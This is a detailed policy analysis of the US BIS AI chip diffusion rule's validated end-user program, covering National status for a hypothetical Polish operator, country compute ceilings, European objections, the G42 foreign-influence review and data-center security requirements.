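A National holder needed a separate authorization for each country where it wanted to operate. BIS did not explain this, but several parts of the program depended on the country. BIS could add requirements beyond the standard guidelines based on the location's risks, it set the ceiling on computing power country by country, and it could ask the host government for assurances. A single approval for Poland and Kenya would have had to combine two sets of conditions.

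Unlike a Universal holder, the Warsaw company could let another Polish firm run its chips, because that firm could apply for National status too. Companies that jointly owned and operated a data center were supposed to apply together.

### The arrangement between governments

The company's eligibility depended on the Polish government, so even a perfect application could fail. Under paragraph 12, BIS accepted a National applicant from the middle group only if "their government" had an arrangement with the US government. Section 748.15 is less strict and refers to a different government. It provides that assurances from the country where the applicant wants to operate "may be sought" before BIS grants the status.

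For a Polish company building in Poland, both provisions refer to the Polish government, and they conflict only on whether the arrangement was compulsory. The eligibility conditions have the stricter wording, so a careful company would have assumed the arrangement was compulsory. Hughes Hubbard & Reed also read it that way, and noted that BIS had not defined it.

The requirement probably exists because a company cannot promise how its government will behave. It can install cameras and vet its staff, but it can't commit Poland to enforce export controls or not to interfere with the chips. Companies could try to start talks between the Polish and US governments. BIS asked ordinary license applicants who wanted more chips than the country's cap allowed to name the officials in their government whom it should contact.

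BIS did not make clear whether the agreement for National status was the same one that could double a country's cap. If it was, the agreement that let the Warsaw company apply would also have raised Poland's cap for everyone else.

Either government could end the arrangement. BIS could then choose to revoke the status of National holders and, "as appropriate", the ability of Universal holders to operate in that country. An American company with Universal status might have lost only its ability to operate in Poland, while the Warsaw company might have lost its only approval, possibly because of a dispute between the two governments in which it had no part. The guidelines don't specify what would have happened to chips already installed.

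BIS required an arrangement only for National applicants, and mentioned Universal holders only in the sentence about ending an arrangement. Hughes Hubbard & Reed went further than the text in writing that Universal holders, too, could not benefit from the rule in a middle-group country without an arrangement. The result is a little odd, because an American company with Universal status could build in a country that had never signed an arrangement, yet BIS could force it out of a country that had signed and then withdrawn. BIS could have closed most of this gap through the conditions it reserved the right to set when a Universal holder entered a new country.

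### The quarterly ceilings

BIS set a ceiling on the total computing power each National holder could install in one country. The ceiling rose every quarter until the start of 2027. The table converts it to H100s at 15,832 TPP each. The last column gives the worldwide fleet size at which a Universal holder's 7% allowance for one country would equal the ceiling.

| Period | Ceiling in TPP | H100-equivalents | Universal fleet needed to match it |
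|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 39,980 | 0.57 million |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 59,970 | 0.86 million |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 79,960 | 1.14 million |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 99,960 | 1.43 million |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 119,950 | 1.71 million |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 169,920 | 2.43 million |
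| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 219,900 | 3.14 million |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 269,880 | 3.86 million |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 319,860 | 4.57 million |

BIS seems to have started from round numbers of H100s. Every ceiling is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, the figure for one H100. The ceilings start at 40,000 H100s and rise by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter up to 320,000. The White House's figure of 320,000 GPUs "over the next two years" is therefore the end point, and a company approved in mid-2025 could have installed only a fraction of that at first.

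Each figure is a running total, so a company with 60,000 H100-equivalents in Poland in the second quarter of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the third. Chips no longer counted if they broke or if the company lost them, sold them or moved them elsewhere, so it could replace old equipment without using up its allowance.

BIS provided that a National holder's chips "do not count towards or impact country allocations", and that several holders could operate in one country, each with its own ceiling. In 2027, three holders in Poland could have had a total of 960,000 H100-equivalents while the country's cap of 49,900 remained available to everyone else.

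BIS based the ceilings on the size of the clusters that train the largest AI models and on how fast it expected those clusters to grow. It aimed to keep each ceiling about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed for the most advanced models. The ceiling was about 120,000 H100s in early 2026 and 320,000 in early 2027. Taken at face value, the 12-month lag means BIS expected frontier training to need those amounts in early 2025 and early 2026.

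The ceilings allowed a National holder enough chips to train a model with controlled weights, but the framework banned National holders from such training outside the allied group. BIS began to control a model's weights at 10^26 training operations. An H100's TPP corresponds to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves a third of that speed, 40,000 H100s reach the threshold in about three months and 320,000 reach it in about 11 days.

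BIS set no figures for the years after 2027. It planned to review the figures annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. A company planning a building meant to last decades would have known its ceiling only through 2027.

### What the Warsaw company could buy

As an ordinary customer, the company could have bought about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year under the small-order exception. To buy more, it would have needed licenses under Poland's national cap. BIS reserved no share of the cap for anyone, so in theory one company could have used all of it. Three years of small orders would have brought the total to about 55,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, little more than half of what the company wanted for 2026.

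Suppose instead that other Polish buyers already hold licenses for 20,000. The company can get licenses for 29,900 more before BIS applies a policy of denial. If Poland and the United States have agreed to double the cap, it can get licenses for 79,800, still short of its plan.

With National status, the company's plan of 100,000 would have fit under its own ceiling from January 2026, regardless of what other Polish buyers did. By the end of that year it could have had 270,000. But in the first quarter of 2025, the ceiling for a National holder was below the cap for the whole country. It did not pass a doubled cap until the last quarter of that year, and then by 0.2%. A Polish company that expected little competition for licenses therefore did not have much reason to hurry its application.

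Chips the company had bought before it gained the status would probably have counted toward its ceiling, because BIS measured the installed base and not purchases made under the status. Chips it had received under licenses would also have stayed in BIS's running total for Poland, which was based on licenses granted. A company that began with licenses and obtained National status later would have used part of both its own ceiling and Poland's allowance.

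The company would have needed a second National authorization, with its own application, for the data center in Czechia. Hughes Hubbard & Reed gave a similar example of an Indian company with data centers in Kenya and Israel, which needed one approval for each. Czechia would have had a separate ceiling, so by 2027 the company could have run 320,000 H100-equivalents in each country. BIS set no overall limit across countries and required no minimum share at home. With both approvals, the company could also have moved chips from Warsaw to a Czech site, and they would have stopped counting toward the Polish ceiling.

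Of the two provisions on government arrangements, section 748.15 refers to the Czech government as the host, while paragraph 12 seems to refer to the applicant's own government in Warsaw. To be safe, the company would have wanted arrangements with both. If paragraph 12 does refer to the Polish government, the end of the Polish arrangement might also have ended the company's Czech approval.

Without the second approval, the company would have been an ordinary customer in Czechia, competing for licenses under the Czech cap. It also could not have doubled its small orders, because the yearly limit applied to the ultimate parent wherever the chips went.

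If the company had preferred to build in Germany, it could not have used License Exception AIA, because its headquarters was outside the allied group. It could have applied for National status for Germany as well, since that status was available for data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group. The ban on training frontier models outside the allied group would not have stopped it from training its own in Germany.

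### Local operators against American ones

By 2027, a Universal holder would need about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide before its 7% allowance in Poland exceeded the Warsaw company's ceiling. The American company in the earlier example, with one million, could place 70,000 in Poland. That was more than a National holder could have in the first half of 2025, but less than it could have from July onward.

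The American company's allowance would have grown with its fleet. If the fleet had doubled every year from one million in January 2025, the allowance in Poland would have reached 140,000 in January 2026, above the National ceiling of 120,000. It would have fallen slightly below the ceiling in April 2026, when the ceiling's quarterly increases became larger, and passed it again around March 2027. The two limits were therefore about equal for the largest, fastest-growing companies. The Polish company could build more in Poland than any smaller foreign competitor with Universal status.

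That advantage helped only a company with the money and customers to use it. At the earlier rough figure of 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, 320,000 of them would draw about 450 megawatts. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reports that Poland's government announced plans in November 2024 to invest 1 billion zloty (€235 million) in AI. If a chip with its server costs €30,000, that would buy fewer than 8,000 chips. Few companies headquartered in the middle group could have come near the ceiling, apart from some in the Gulf and perhaps India.

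American companies also had a head start, separate from the ceilings. Until Washington and Warsaw concluded an arrangement, Universal holders could expand in Poland but no Polish company could get National status. Slow negotiations would have favored the American side, and Washington partly controlled their pace.

Local companies with neither status faced the greatest risk. Hughes Hubbard & Reed said the rule would start a race for each country's quota, since latecomers might find the cap full while validated companies kept buying. The firm also expected exporters to give National holders priority, because BIS would list them publicly as buyers who could take large orders without a license. It warned that being left behind by either type of validated competitor "could be existential" for a middle-tier company. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has reason to stress the danger. Its warning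 was plausible for Malaysia, where planned construction far exceeded the cap, but much less so for Poland.

Eight months after the rule's release, a company in a crowded market might well have found it cheaper to rent computing power from an American cloud provider than to compete for licenses. Rhodium Group pointed out that host countries could get around their caps through Universal holders. However, foreign companies would then have owned the computing power in those countries.

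### The objections from Brussels, Warsaw and Bern

The European Commission objected on January 13, 2025, the day BIS released the rule, as Agence Europe's *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden* reported. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, argued in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that unrestricted sales to the whole EU were in America's economic and security interest. They wrote that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". They had already raised the matter with the Biden administration and looked forward to discussing it with the next one.

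The rule put ten EU members in the allied group and 17 in the middle group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a February 11 debate, lists the 17, which include Austria, Luxembourg, Portugal and every country that has joined since 2004. Members of the Parliament complained that the division challenged the single market and endangered a common European approach to AI.

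The complaint had a practical basis. A German company could truck almost anything from Berlin to a subsidiary in Poznań without a customs check, but it needed U.S. government approval to send a server of H100s bought under License Exception AIA.

Poland's government protested most loudly. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said that Washington had not told Poland it was coming. *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), from the Polish state news agency PAP, reports that a deputy foreign minister spoke with the US ambassador on January 15, after which the ministry said the American side had committed to political and technical consultations. President Andrzej Duda complained that the United States had not placed Poland among its most trusted countries, in remarks translated in Small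 Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025). The article cites American sales of F-35 fighters to Poland as evidence that Washington did trust the country with sensitive technology.

Polish officials conceded that the cap would do little immediate harm. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, said on the radio that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit and that the trouble would come later. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) counted about 5,000 advanced GPUs in the country, mostly at universities and research centers, and compared that number with the cap of 50,000. Both comparisons understate the room Poland had, because BIS did not count chips exported before 2025. Nearly all of those 5,000 were therefore outside the cap, and the whole allowance was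 still available.

Standerski's worry about planning was better founded. According to Small Wars Journal, he said the limits ran to 2027 but a new administration might completely rearrange them, which made public procurement difficult. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, objected to the rule because he interpreted it to mean that middle-group countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence.

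Swiss economics minister Guy Parmelin told the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag that restricting Switzerland would be "an own goal for the US" because its federal technology institutes also produced innovations that mattered to Americans, Swissinfo reported. According to *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*, published by the Swiss electronics retailer Digitec, Parmelin complained that the classification was not transparent and asked whether the reason was security or a wish to slow Swiss development. Switzerland later hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, according to Swissinfo.

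BIS had published only two general criteria for the allied group, on preventing diversion and on using AI for shared security interests, and did not say which of them Poland or Switzerland had failed to meet. Standerski told Reuters in March that the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason for Poland's classification. Rhodium Group noted that the rule had no procedure for moving up to the allied group, so even a government willing to tighten its export controls could not know what would be enough.

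The administration replied that the middle group still had a way to buy in bulk. In the preamble, BIS said the national caps were meant partly to encourage companies to qualify for validated status, which would give them "significantly larger quantities" of chips. The White House presented National status as a way for trusted companies to serve local, governmental and regional customers.

This is a fairly strong answer to the concern about quantity. PISM itself wrote that certified companies could buy around 320,000 GPUs outside the country's pool, more than six times the cap and far beyond anything planned in Poland. But the route depended on an arrangement whose contents BIS had not defined and which a company could not conclude for itself. It also didn't address Sankowski's complaint, because BIS had deliberately set the ceilings a generation behind the frontier and barred holders from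 training the most advanced models in Poland. For the Commission, requiring a special procedure of Polish companies but not German ones was part of the problem.

Polish officials hoped the new administration would change Poland's status. Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, and Standerski said in March that he saw "a big chance" of Poland joining the allied group. The government sent its views to the US consultation, which was open until May 15, Polskie Radio reported.

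## Ownership and foreign ties, tested on the public record of G42

The Warsaw company's main uncertainty was its own government, while a company in the Gulf might have had more trouble explaining its links to China. G42, an AI and cloud group in Abu Dhabi, was among the few middle-group companies that could have come near a National holder's ceiling. It had bought data center equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology firms.

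Paragraphs 2, 3 and 13 of Supplement No. 10 set conditions on ownership and foreign ties. They applied to both Universal and National holders, and the main ones also covered a holder's parents and subsidiaries. BIS never ruled on G42 under these provisions, so any view of how it would have judged the company's ties is inference. There is no public sign that G42 applied. It would have needed National status, which required an arrangement between the UAE and the United States. The public evidence about its ties comes from press reports, a congressional committee and the companies themselves.

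### Ties to armed forces and intelligence agencies

Under paragraph 2, BIS required the whole corporate group to be free of ties to "military end users" and "military-intelligence end users". The EAR defines military end users as armed forces, national police, government intelligence agencies and anyone whose work is meant to support military uses, and military-intelligence end users as the intelligence units of armed forces. BIS counted research agreements and joint activities as ties and set no minimum size, so one joint project could have been enough. The phrase "must be free" suggests that only current ties mattered, but BIS did not say how long ago a past tie had to have ended. The condition also applied to staff "in their professional capacities", which would include a manager's second job but not a private friendship.

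The EAR's definition of a military end user doesn't name any country. China and the other targeted countries appear in a separate license requirement, which paragraph 2 does not cite. Read literally, the condition would have disqualified any American cloud company that works for the Pentagon. BIS can't have meant that and probably had the embargoed group in mind. The difference matters for G42 because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. G42's links to its own government might have disqualified it on the literal reading, but only links to forces such as China's counted on the more sensible one.

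The most detailed public case against G42 is a January 3, 2024 letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). In it, the committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters generally cannot supply without a license. Gallagher wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies.

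Most of the links in the letter run through G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, or affiliated companies. Xiao had held leadership positions at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware developer DarkMatter, and had a leadership role at an Abu Dhabi university that, according to the letter, had extensive relationships with Chinese universities subject to US military end-user controls. The university was neither a parent nor a subsidiary of G42, so paragraph 2 could have covered the university's research only through Xiao's role. The reviewing agencies would surely have asked for an explanation, but the letter alone does not establish a breach.

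In October 2025, the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation, according to Middle East Eye. US intelligence agencies had reportedly learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, but if its report is accurate, the agencies reviewing an application in early 2025 could have had information that the public lacked. Even then, G42's link to the Chinese military would have been indirect, through Huawei, and BIS would have had to decide whether selling to a military supplier was itself a tie to the military.

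### Huawei equipment and other Chinese products

Paragraph 3, which covered equipment, investments and financing, required a holder to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips and networking gear from companies headquartered in the embargoed group. It also had to show this for equipment and services on a Federal Communications Commission list of security risks, which includes Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment and, for some uses, Hikvision surveillance cameras. Holders also had to obey Commerce's bans on particular foreign technology products, such as its 2024 ban on Kaspersky antivirus software.

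The condition covered complete servers as well as AI chips such as Huawei's. Read literally, it ruled out dependence on AI servers that Lenovo, a Chinese company, builds around Nvidia chips. BIS did not define "dependency," so it is unclear whether a few old switches in a back office would have counted.

G42's ties to Huawei were a real problem, and also the easiest one to fix. Fortune (2023) reported that Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data center equipment. In late 2023 Xiao announced that G42 would phase out buying Huawei hardware, and told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

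A promise to stop buying would not have met the condition, because the installed machines would have stayed in use. By April 2024, G42 had reportedly agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). NDTV later reported that the company had removed Huawei equipment from its systems. Nobody has published an inventory. G42 also had businesses outside AI, including the health care company M42, and if BIS applied the equipment condition to subsidiaries, the group would have had to check their networks too. US officials could have verified most of this by inspecting the machines on site.

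### Investments and joint ventures in China

Holders also had to follow the US rules on outbound investment, 31 CFR part 850, even if they had no American owners. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that these rules ban some investments in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology or AI, and require investors to notify Treasury of others. They cover purchases of equity, new joint ventures and some loans. Treasury does not review deals case by case, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is allowed. The rules exempt publicly traded securities and apply only to deals completed on or after January 2, 2025.

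Treasury can exempt deals involving people or companies from a country whose government handles the same risks in its own way, but BIS removed this exemption for validated companies. A future exemption for Germany, for example, would not have helped a German company with Universal status. Treasury was still explaining how it would choose such countries in *Factors Related to a Designation Under 31 CFR § 850.501(g)* (2025), published two days after the diffusion rule. Companies outside the United States were to send their notices to BIS with their applications, but BIS did not explain how they should report investments made after approval.

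G42's investments in China would probably not have broken this condition, because they predated the rules. In February 2024 Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 had already sold all of them and no longer needed a physical presence in China (*Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024). Gallagher welcomed the news (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024).

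The sale may have been incomplete. EnterpriseAM reported that management of the 42X Fund, a $10 billion technology fund that G42 had launched in Shanghai in 2022, passed from a G42 subsidiary to the investment company Lunate. A business information service listed the fund as still holding shares in TikTok's owner ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Changing a fund's manager is different from selling its holdings. If the same people controlled G42 and Lunate, the transfer would have taken the fund outside a test that covers parents and subsidiaries without changing who controlled it. The reports do not establish whether they did.

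BIS required holders to notify the government of all "cooperative activities" with companies headquartered in the embargoed group, or with anyone on the Entity List or the Treasury's main sanctions list, but it did not ban joint ventures with Chinese companies outright. G42 would have had to disclose any remaining part of the Covid vaccine venture it formed with the Chinese state drug company Sinopharm in 2021. American applicants would also have had relationships to disclose, such as Microsoft's with 21Vianet, the local company that operates its Azure cloud service in China.

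### Chinese shareholders and lenders

A holder had to report every ownership stake in it, including rights to acquire shares later, that belonged to a company headquartered in the embargoed group or to anyone on the Entity List or the Treasury's main sanctions list. It also had to report debt to them "from similar financial arrangements". It is unclear whether that phrase covered ordinary bank loans. If it did, many large companies that borrow from groups of international banks would have had loans to report.

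The exemption for small stakes applied only to companies whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in the allied group. The investment had to be worth less than 1% of the company or less than $1 million, whichever was lower, so the $1 million limit applied to any company worth more than $100 million. For a company worth $3 trillion, the exemption covered only stakes below about 0.00003%.

Investors who were affiliated or acting together had to add up their stakes, as did all the agencies and state-controlled companies of one embargoed government, or of its provinces and cities. A Chinese state pension fund and a Chinese state bank with $600,000 each in the same American cloud company would together have exceeded the limit. The company might not have known, because US securities law generally requires investors to disclose holdings in a listed company only once they pass 5%.

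G42 could not have used the exemption because its shares did not trade on an allied exchange, so it would have had to report any Chinese stake, however small. The same was true of companies listed in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi. The owners named in the public record are not Chinese. The House committee's letter lists G42's key investors as Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm. Microsoft also invested in 2024. G42 might therefore have had no shareholders to report, although a private company's full list of owners and lenders is not public.

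Reporting a Chinese stake did not disqualify a company, and paragraph 3 set no maximum. Whether the stake was acceptable depended on paragraph 13.

### The test for foreign influence

Paragraph 13 concerned whether anyone connected with the embargoed group could influence the company. BIS took the test from 32 CFR 117.11(b), part of the rules for US defense contractors, where officials call it FOCI (foreign ownership, control or influence). The government applies it before letting a contractor see classified information.

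A sister regulation for the agencies that run that program, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, defines the concept. A US company is under FOCI if a foreign party has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can come from shares, contracts or influence over board appointments, and it counts even if the foreign party has never used it. To decide, officials weigh eight factors together:

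- any record of spying on US targets;
- enforcement actions for transferring technology without permission;
- compliance with US laws and contracts;
- the sensitivity of the information involved;
- the source and extent of foreign influence, up to the ultimate parent;
- security agreements between the governments;
- ownership or control by a foreign government;
- anything else that shows an ability to influence the company.

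BIS narrowed the test to influence related to Macau or the arms-embargoed countries, so state ownership in the middle group was acceptable in itself. Under paragraph 13, Mubadala could have owned all of G42, and the UAE's national security adviser could have chaired it, and neither fact would have made G42 fail. For a US defense contractor, a Mubadala stake would count as foreign government ownership. A small private company in Singapore with a Chinese lender could have had more trouble than G42 under paragraph 13.

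BIS did not give its reasons. It may have expected governments to own many of the largest buyers in the middle group, and it meant to deal with those governments through the separate arrangements.

In another respect, BIS made the test stricter. A defense contractor with a worrying foreign owner can often still qualify by adopting safeguards. For example, its board can pass a resolution shutting the owner out of classified matters, or the owner can hand its voting rights to government-approved US citizens. BIS required applicants to have "no" FOCI factors related to the embargoed group, and it mentioned no safeguards that could make up for one. Taken literally, the rule made a single factor enough for refusal. But the agencies would probably have looked for a way to approve an applicant they otherwise wanted, since BIS could attach extra conditions to National approvals.

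BIS listed five further factors. Technology transfer, security agreements and the catch-all largely repeat the contractor rules. The other two add financial viability and counterintelligence concerns about managers and owners. The counterintelligence factor was broad, covering concerns about a manager's relations with nationals of an embargoed country as well as with its government. The table applies all five factors to G42.

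| Added factor | Public record on G42 | Likely effect (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial viability | Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft as investors | Favorable, with no evident need for Chinese money |
| Counterintelligence concerns about managers and owners | Xiao's posts in a network of companies with Chinese branches | The hardest factor for G42 |
| Enforcement record or unauthorized technology transfer | No known US penalty against G42, but the 2025 report on missile technology | Dependent on intelligence the public can't see |
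| Security agreements | Long-standing US defense cooperation with the UAE | Favorable |
| Any other ability to influence the company | Former Huawei equipment and Chinese investments | Weaker after the changes of 2023 and 2024 |

The concerns about Xiao rest on more than the House committee's letter. The Wire China found that Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015, with Xiao as executive director, and signed an agreement with Huawei two years later. The Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee pointed out that Xiao had renounced US citizenship. None of this shows that anyone in China could give Xiao orders, but officials applying paragraph 13 did not need proof of that, since BIS asked only whether there was a concern.

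### The agreement with Microsoft

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on security and legal compliance, which they had drafted in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloomberg reported that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department the year before to scale back in China.

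The deal resembles the safeguards that defense contractors use, with an American on the board and written commitments, but it would not have met the contractor standard. That standard requires outside directors to be US citizens who live in the United States and have had no prior involvement with the company, its affiliates or its foreign owner. Smith ran a company that had invested in G42 and was one of its main suppliers.

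Still, that commercial relationship may have been more useful than an independent director. Once G42's data platform ran on Azure, Microsoft could see much more of G42's operations than a director could from board papers. But Microsoft also had a financial interest in G42 keeping its access to American technology. The companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what G42 promised about China or what would happen if it broke a promise.

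By the time BIS wrote the diffusion rule, G42 had probably met the equipment condition or come close, and it had no known Chinese owner. The allegations about military technology and the concerns about Xiao were harder to resolve. BIS later approved G42 for license-free chips without making a finding under Supplement No. 10. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) describes the approval, which BIS gave under a separate rule of July 2026 on condition that G42 become a US company by April 2027.

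### Could these checks find hidden control?

Applicants supplied most of the evidence about their own ownership and business ties. False answers risked penalties and loss of the status, which would have deterred a large company with much to lose. But someone secretly acting for a Chinese buyer would have omitted the important facts. ISI, which advises defense contractors on security, warns that companies tied to hostile countries sometimes buy a stake too small to report and then negotiate board seats or access to intellectual property. BIS's very low threshold dealt with small stakes but could do little about influence that involved no ownership stake.

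G42's links with China came out by other means, including a November 2023 New York Times report and company documents that congressional staff obtained. *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, in The Jerusalem Post, summarizes a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that CIA operative Jonny Gannon first investigated those links and later helped Abu Dhabi meet Washington's security demands. NDTV adds that Gannon reportedly gave Emirati officials quiet hints so they could fix problems, and that this approach divided Washington.

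The hints may have made G42 safer, since the company did remove equipment and tighten its compliance. But its improved record also partly reflects advance warning of what American officials would look for. A validation process has the same difficulty, because applicants can learn from the published criteria what to fix before they are reviewed.

The diversion cases that became public in 2025 suggest where ownership checks would have helped. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, was helping Chinese firms get around the controls. Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. A check under paragraph 13 would easily have found the company's origins, which were in corporate records. It would have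 been harder to establish whether its former owners still had a say in its decisions, and an application form would not have been enough to do so.

Other cases involved smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, including to China. Prosecutors said people in the network put a fake company's labels on the chips and falsified the shipping papers. Smugglers like these would have had no reason to apply for validated status and submit to inspections. They could instead have tried the small-order exception, which only required a buyer to certify its own eligibility.

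BIS later used a simpler test. In November 2026 it cited diversion risk when it extended license requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials can check where a company is headquartered in public records within minutes, while a FOCI review needs investigators and access to intelligence.

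BIS was short of staff even without thousands of pages of ownership records to check. According to the headline of The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026), the head of BIS had called its enforcement understaffed. Intelligence agencies, Congress and reporters spent years examining G42, a prominent company with a famous chairman, but the End-User Review Committee was supposed to decide on each applicant in about a month.

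## Security standards, applied to an existing commercial data center

Paragraphs 14 to 18 of Supplement No. 10, which covered security, were easier to check than the ownership rules, because an inspector can see whether a server hall has windows much more easily than whether a manager answers to Beijing. These security paragraphs applied to both Universal and National status. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) noted that holders of either status had to certify to paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

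Suppose the Warsaw company already ran a 20-megawatt data center outside the city, where banks and retailers kept their servers. It had a fence, cameras, a daytime guard at the gate and an ISO 27001 certificate. At the earlier rough figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site could power about 14,000 H100s. That was far more than the small-order exception allowed, so the company wanted to fill the site under National status.

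### From ISO 27001 to FedRAMP High

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside auditor checks that a company has identified its risks, has chosen measures against them, and keeps reviewing both. An annex lists 93 possible measures, but the company decides which ones apply and which parts of its business the certificate covers. Two certified data centers can therefore have different protections.

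BIS instead required a fixed list of security measures. Under paragraph 14, the site had to comply with NIST 800-53, a long catalog of these measures, called controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had to do so in a way consistent with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the US government's program for assessing cloud services before its agencies buy them (Crowell & Moring, *FedRAMP 20x*, 2025). High, its top level, is for unclassified systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects, and it includes about 410 controls.

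The Warsaw site would have had some of these controls already, since any bank's supplier needs backups, access rules and a plan for incidents. FedRAMP differed mostly in how specific its requirements were. For example, ISO 27001 lets a company choose its own encryption software, while FedRAMP accepts only encryption modules that have passed a US government testing program. Meeting that one control could have meant replacing working firewalls.

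BIS also listed nine controls by number:

- access rights based on each person's job (AC-3(7));
- practical security exercises for staff, such as fake phishing emails (AT-2(1));
- attempts by hired testers to break into the building (CA-8(3));
- a list of banned software (CM-7(4));
- a rule that only privileged users may install programs (CM-11(2));
- a security operations center, meaning a team that watches for attacks and responds (IR-4(14));
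- guards at chosen entrances around the clock (PE-3(3));
- money for security in the company's budget plans (PM-3);
- security rules for contractors' staff (PS-7).

Some items on the list are redundant. FedRAMP High already includes PS-7 and requires blocking all software that is not on an approved list, so a second list of banned programs would have added little. The operations center and the night guards would have been the expensive items for a site of this size.

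BIS required an accredited assessor to attest each year that the site complied, and the company had to make the attestation available to BIS. Only assessors that FedRAMP recognized and that had already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level qualified. BIS did not ask the company to obtain a FedRAMP authorization, which would have made little sense for a Polish firm with no American agencies as customers.

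### Windows, guards and seizure

BIS's physical security rules banned windows in server core areas and required either a roving guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. BIS also applied three sections of the Pentagon's design criteria for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Purpose-built data halls seldom have windows, and an operator could cheaply brick up any in a converted office building or warehouse.

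An operator that chose sensors over patrols would still have had to pay for some guards, because PE-3(3) separately called for guards at entrances day and night. Paragraph 14 doesn't specify who had to arrive within 15 minutes. For a site outside Warsaw, a contract with a private security firm would probably have been enough, but a remote site might have needed its own response team.

The company also needed procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS did not define seizure. Armed robbery clearly qualifies, and a government takeover of the site probably does too. The company could install barriers and alarms against robbers. If Polish police arrived with a court order, it could erase data and notify BIS, but it could hardly stop them from taking the chips.

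The site needed hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering. Seals on server cases and checks on the start-up software would be typical measures, though BIS named none. The company also had to plan layered defenses after analyzing who might attack, where the site was weak, how likely an attack was and how much harm it would do.

BIS wrote that these physical rules covered "all VEU data centers". Read literally, that wording would have required an American holder to apply them to its existing sites in Ohio as well as to the new one in Malaysia. BIS did not limit the rules to sites that received chips under the status, though it may have meant to.

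### Logs, dedicated machines and the six-month test

Paragraph 15, which dealt specifically with AI, required the company to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a 2024 information sheet from the US National Security Agency, and meet the related goals from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The sheet is voluntary advice for most readers, and some of it is loosely worded, so an assessor would have had to decide what full compliance meant. The company also had to log how people used its systems, including outside programming interfaces and tools for fine-tuning models (training an existing model further on new data).

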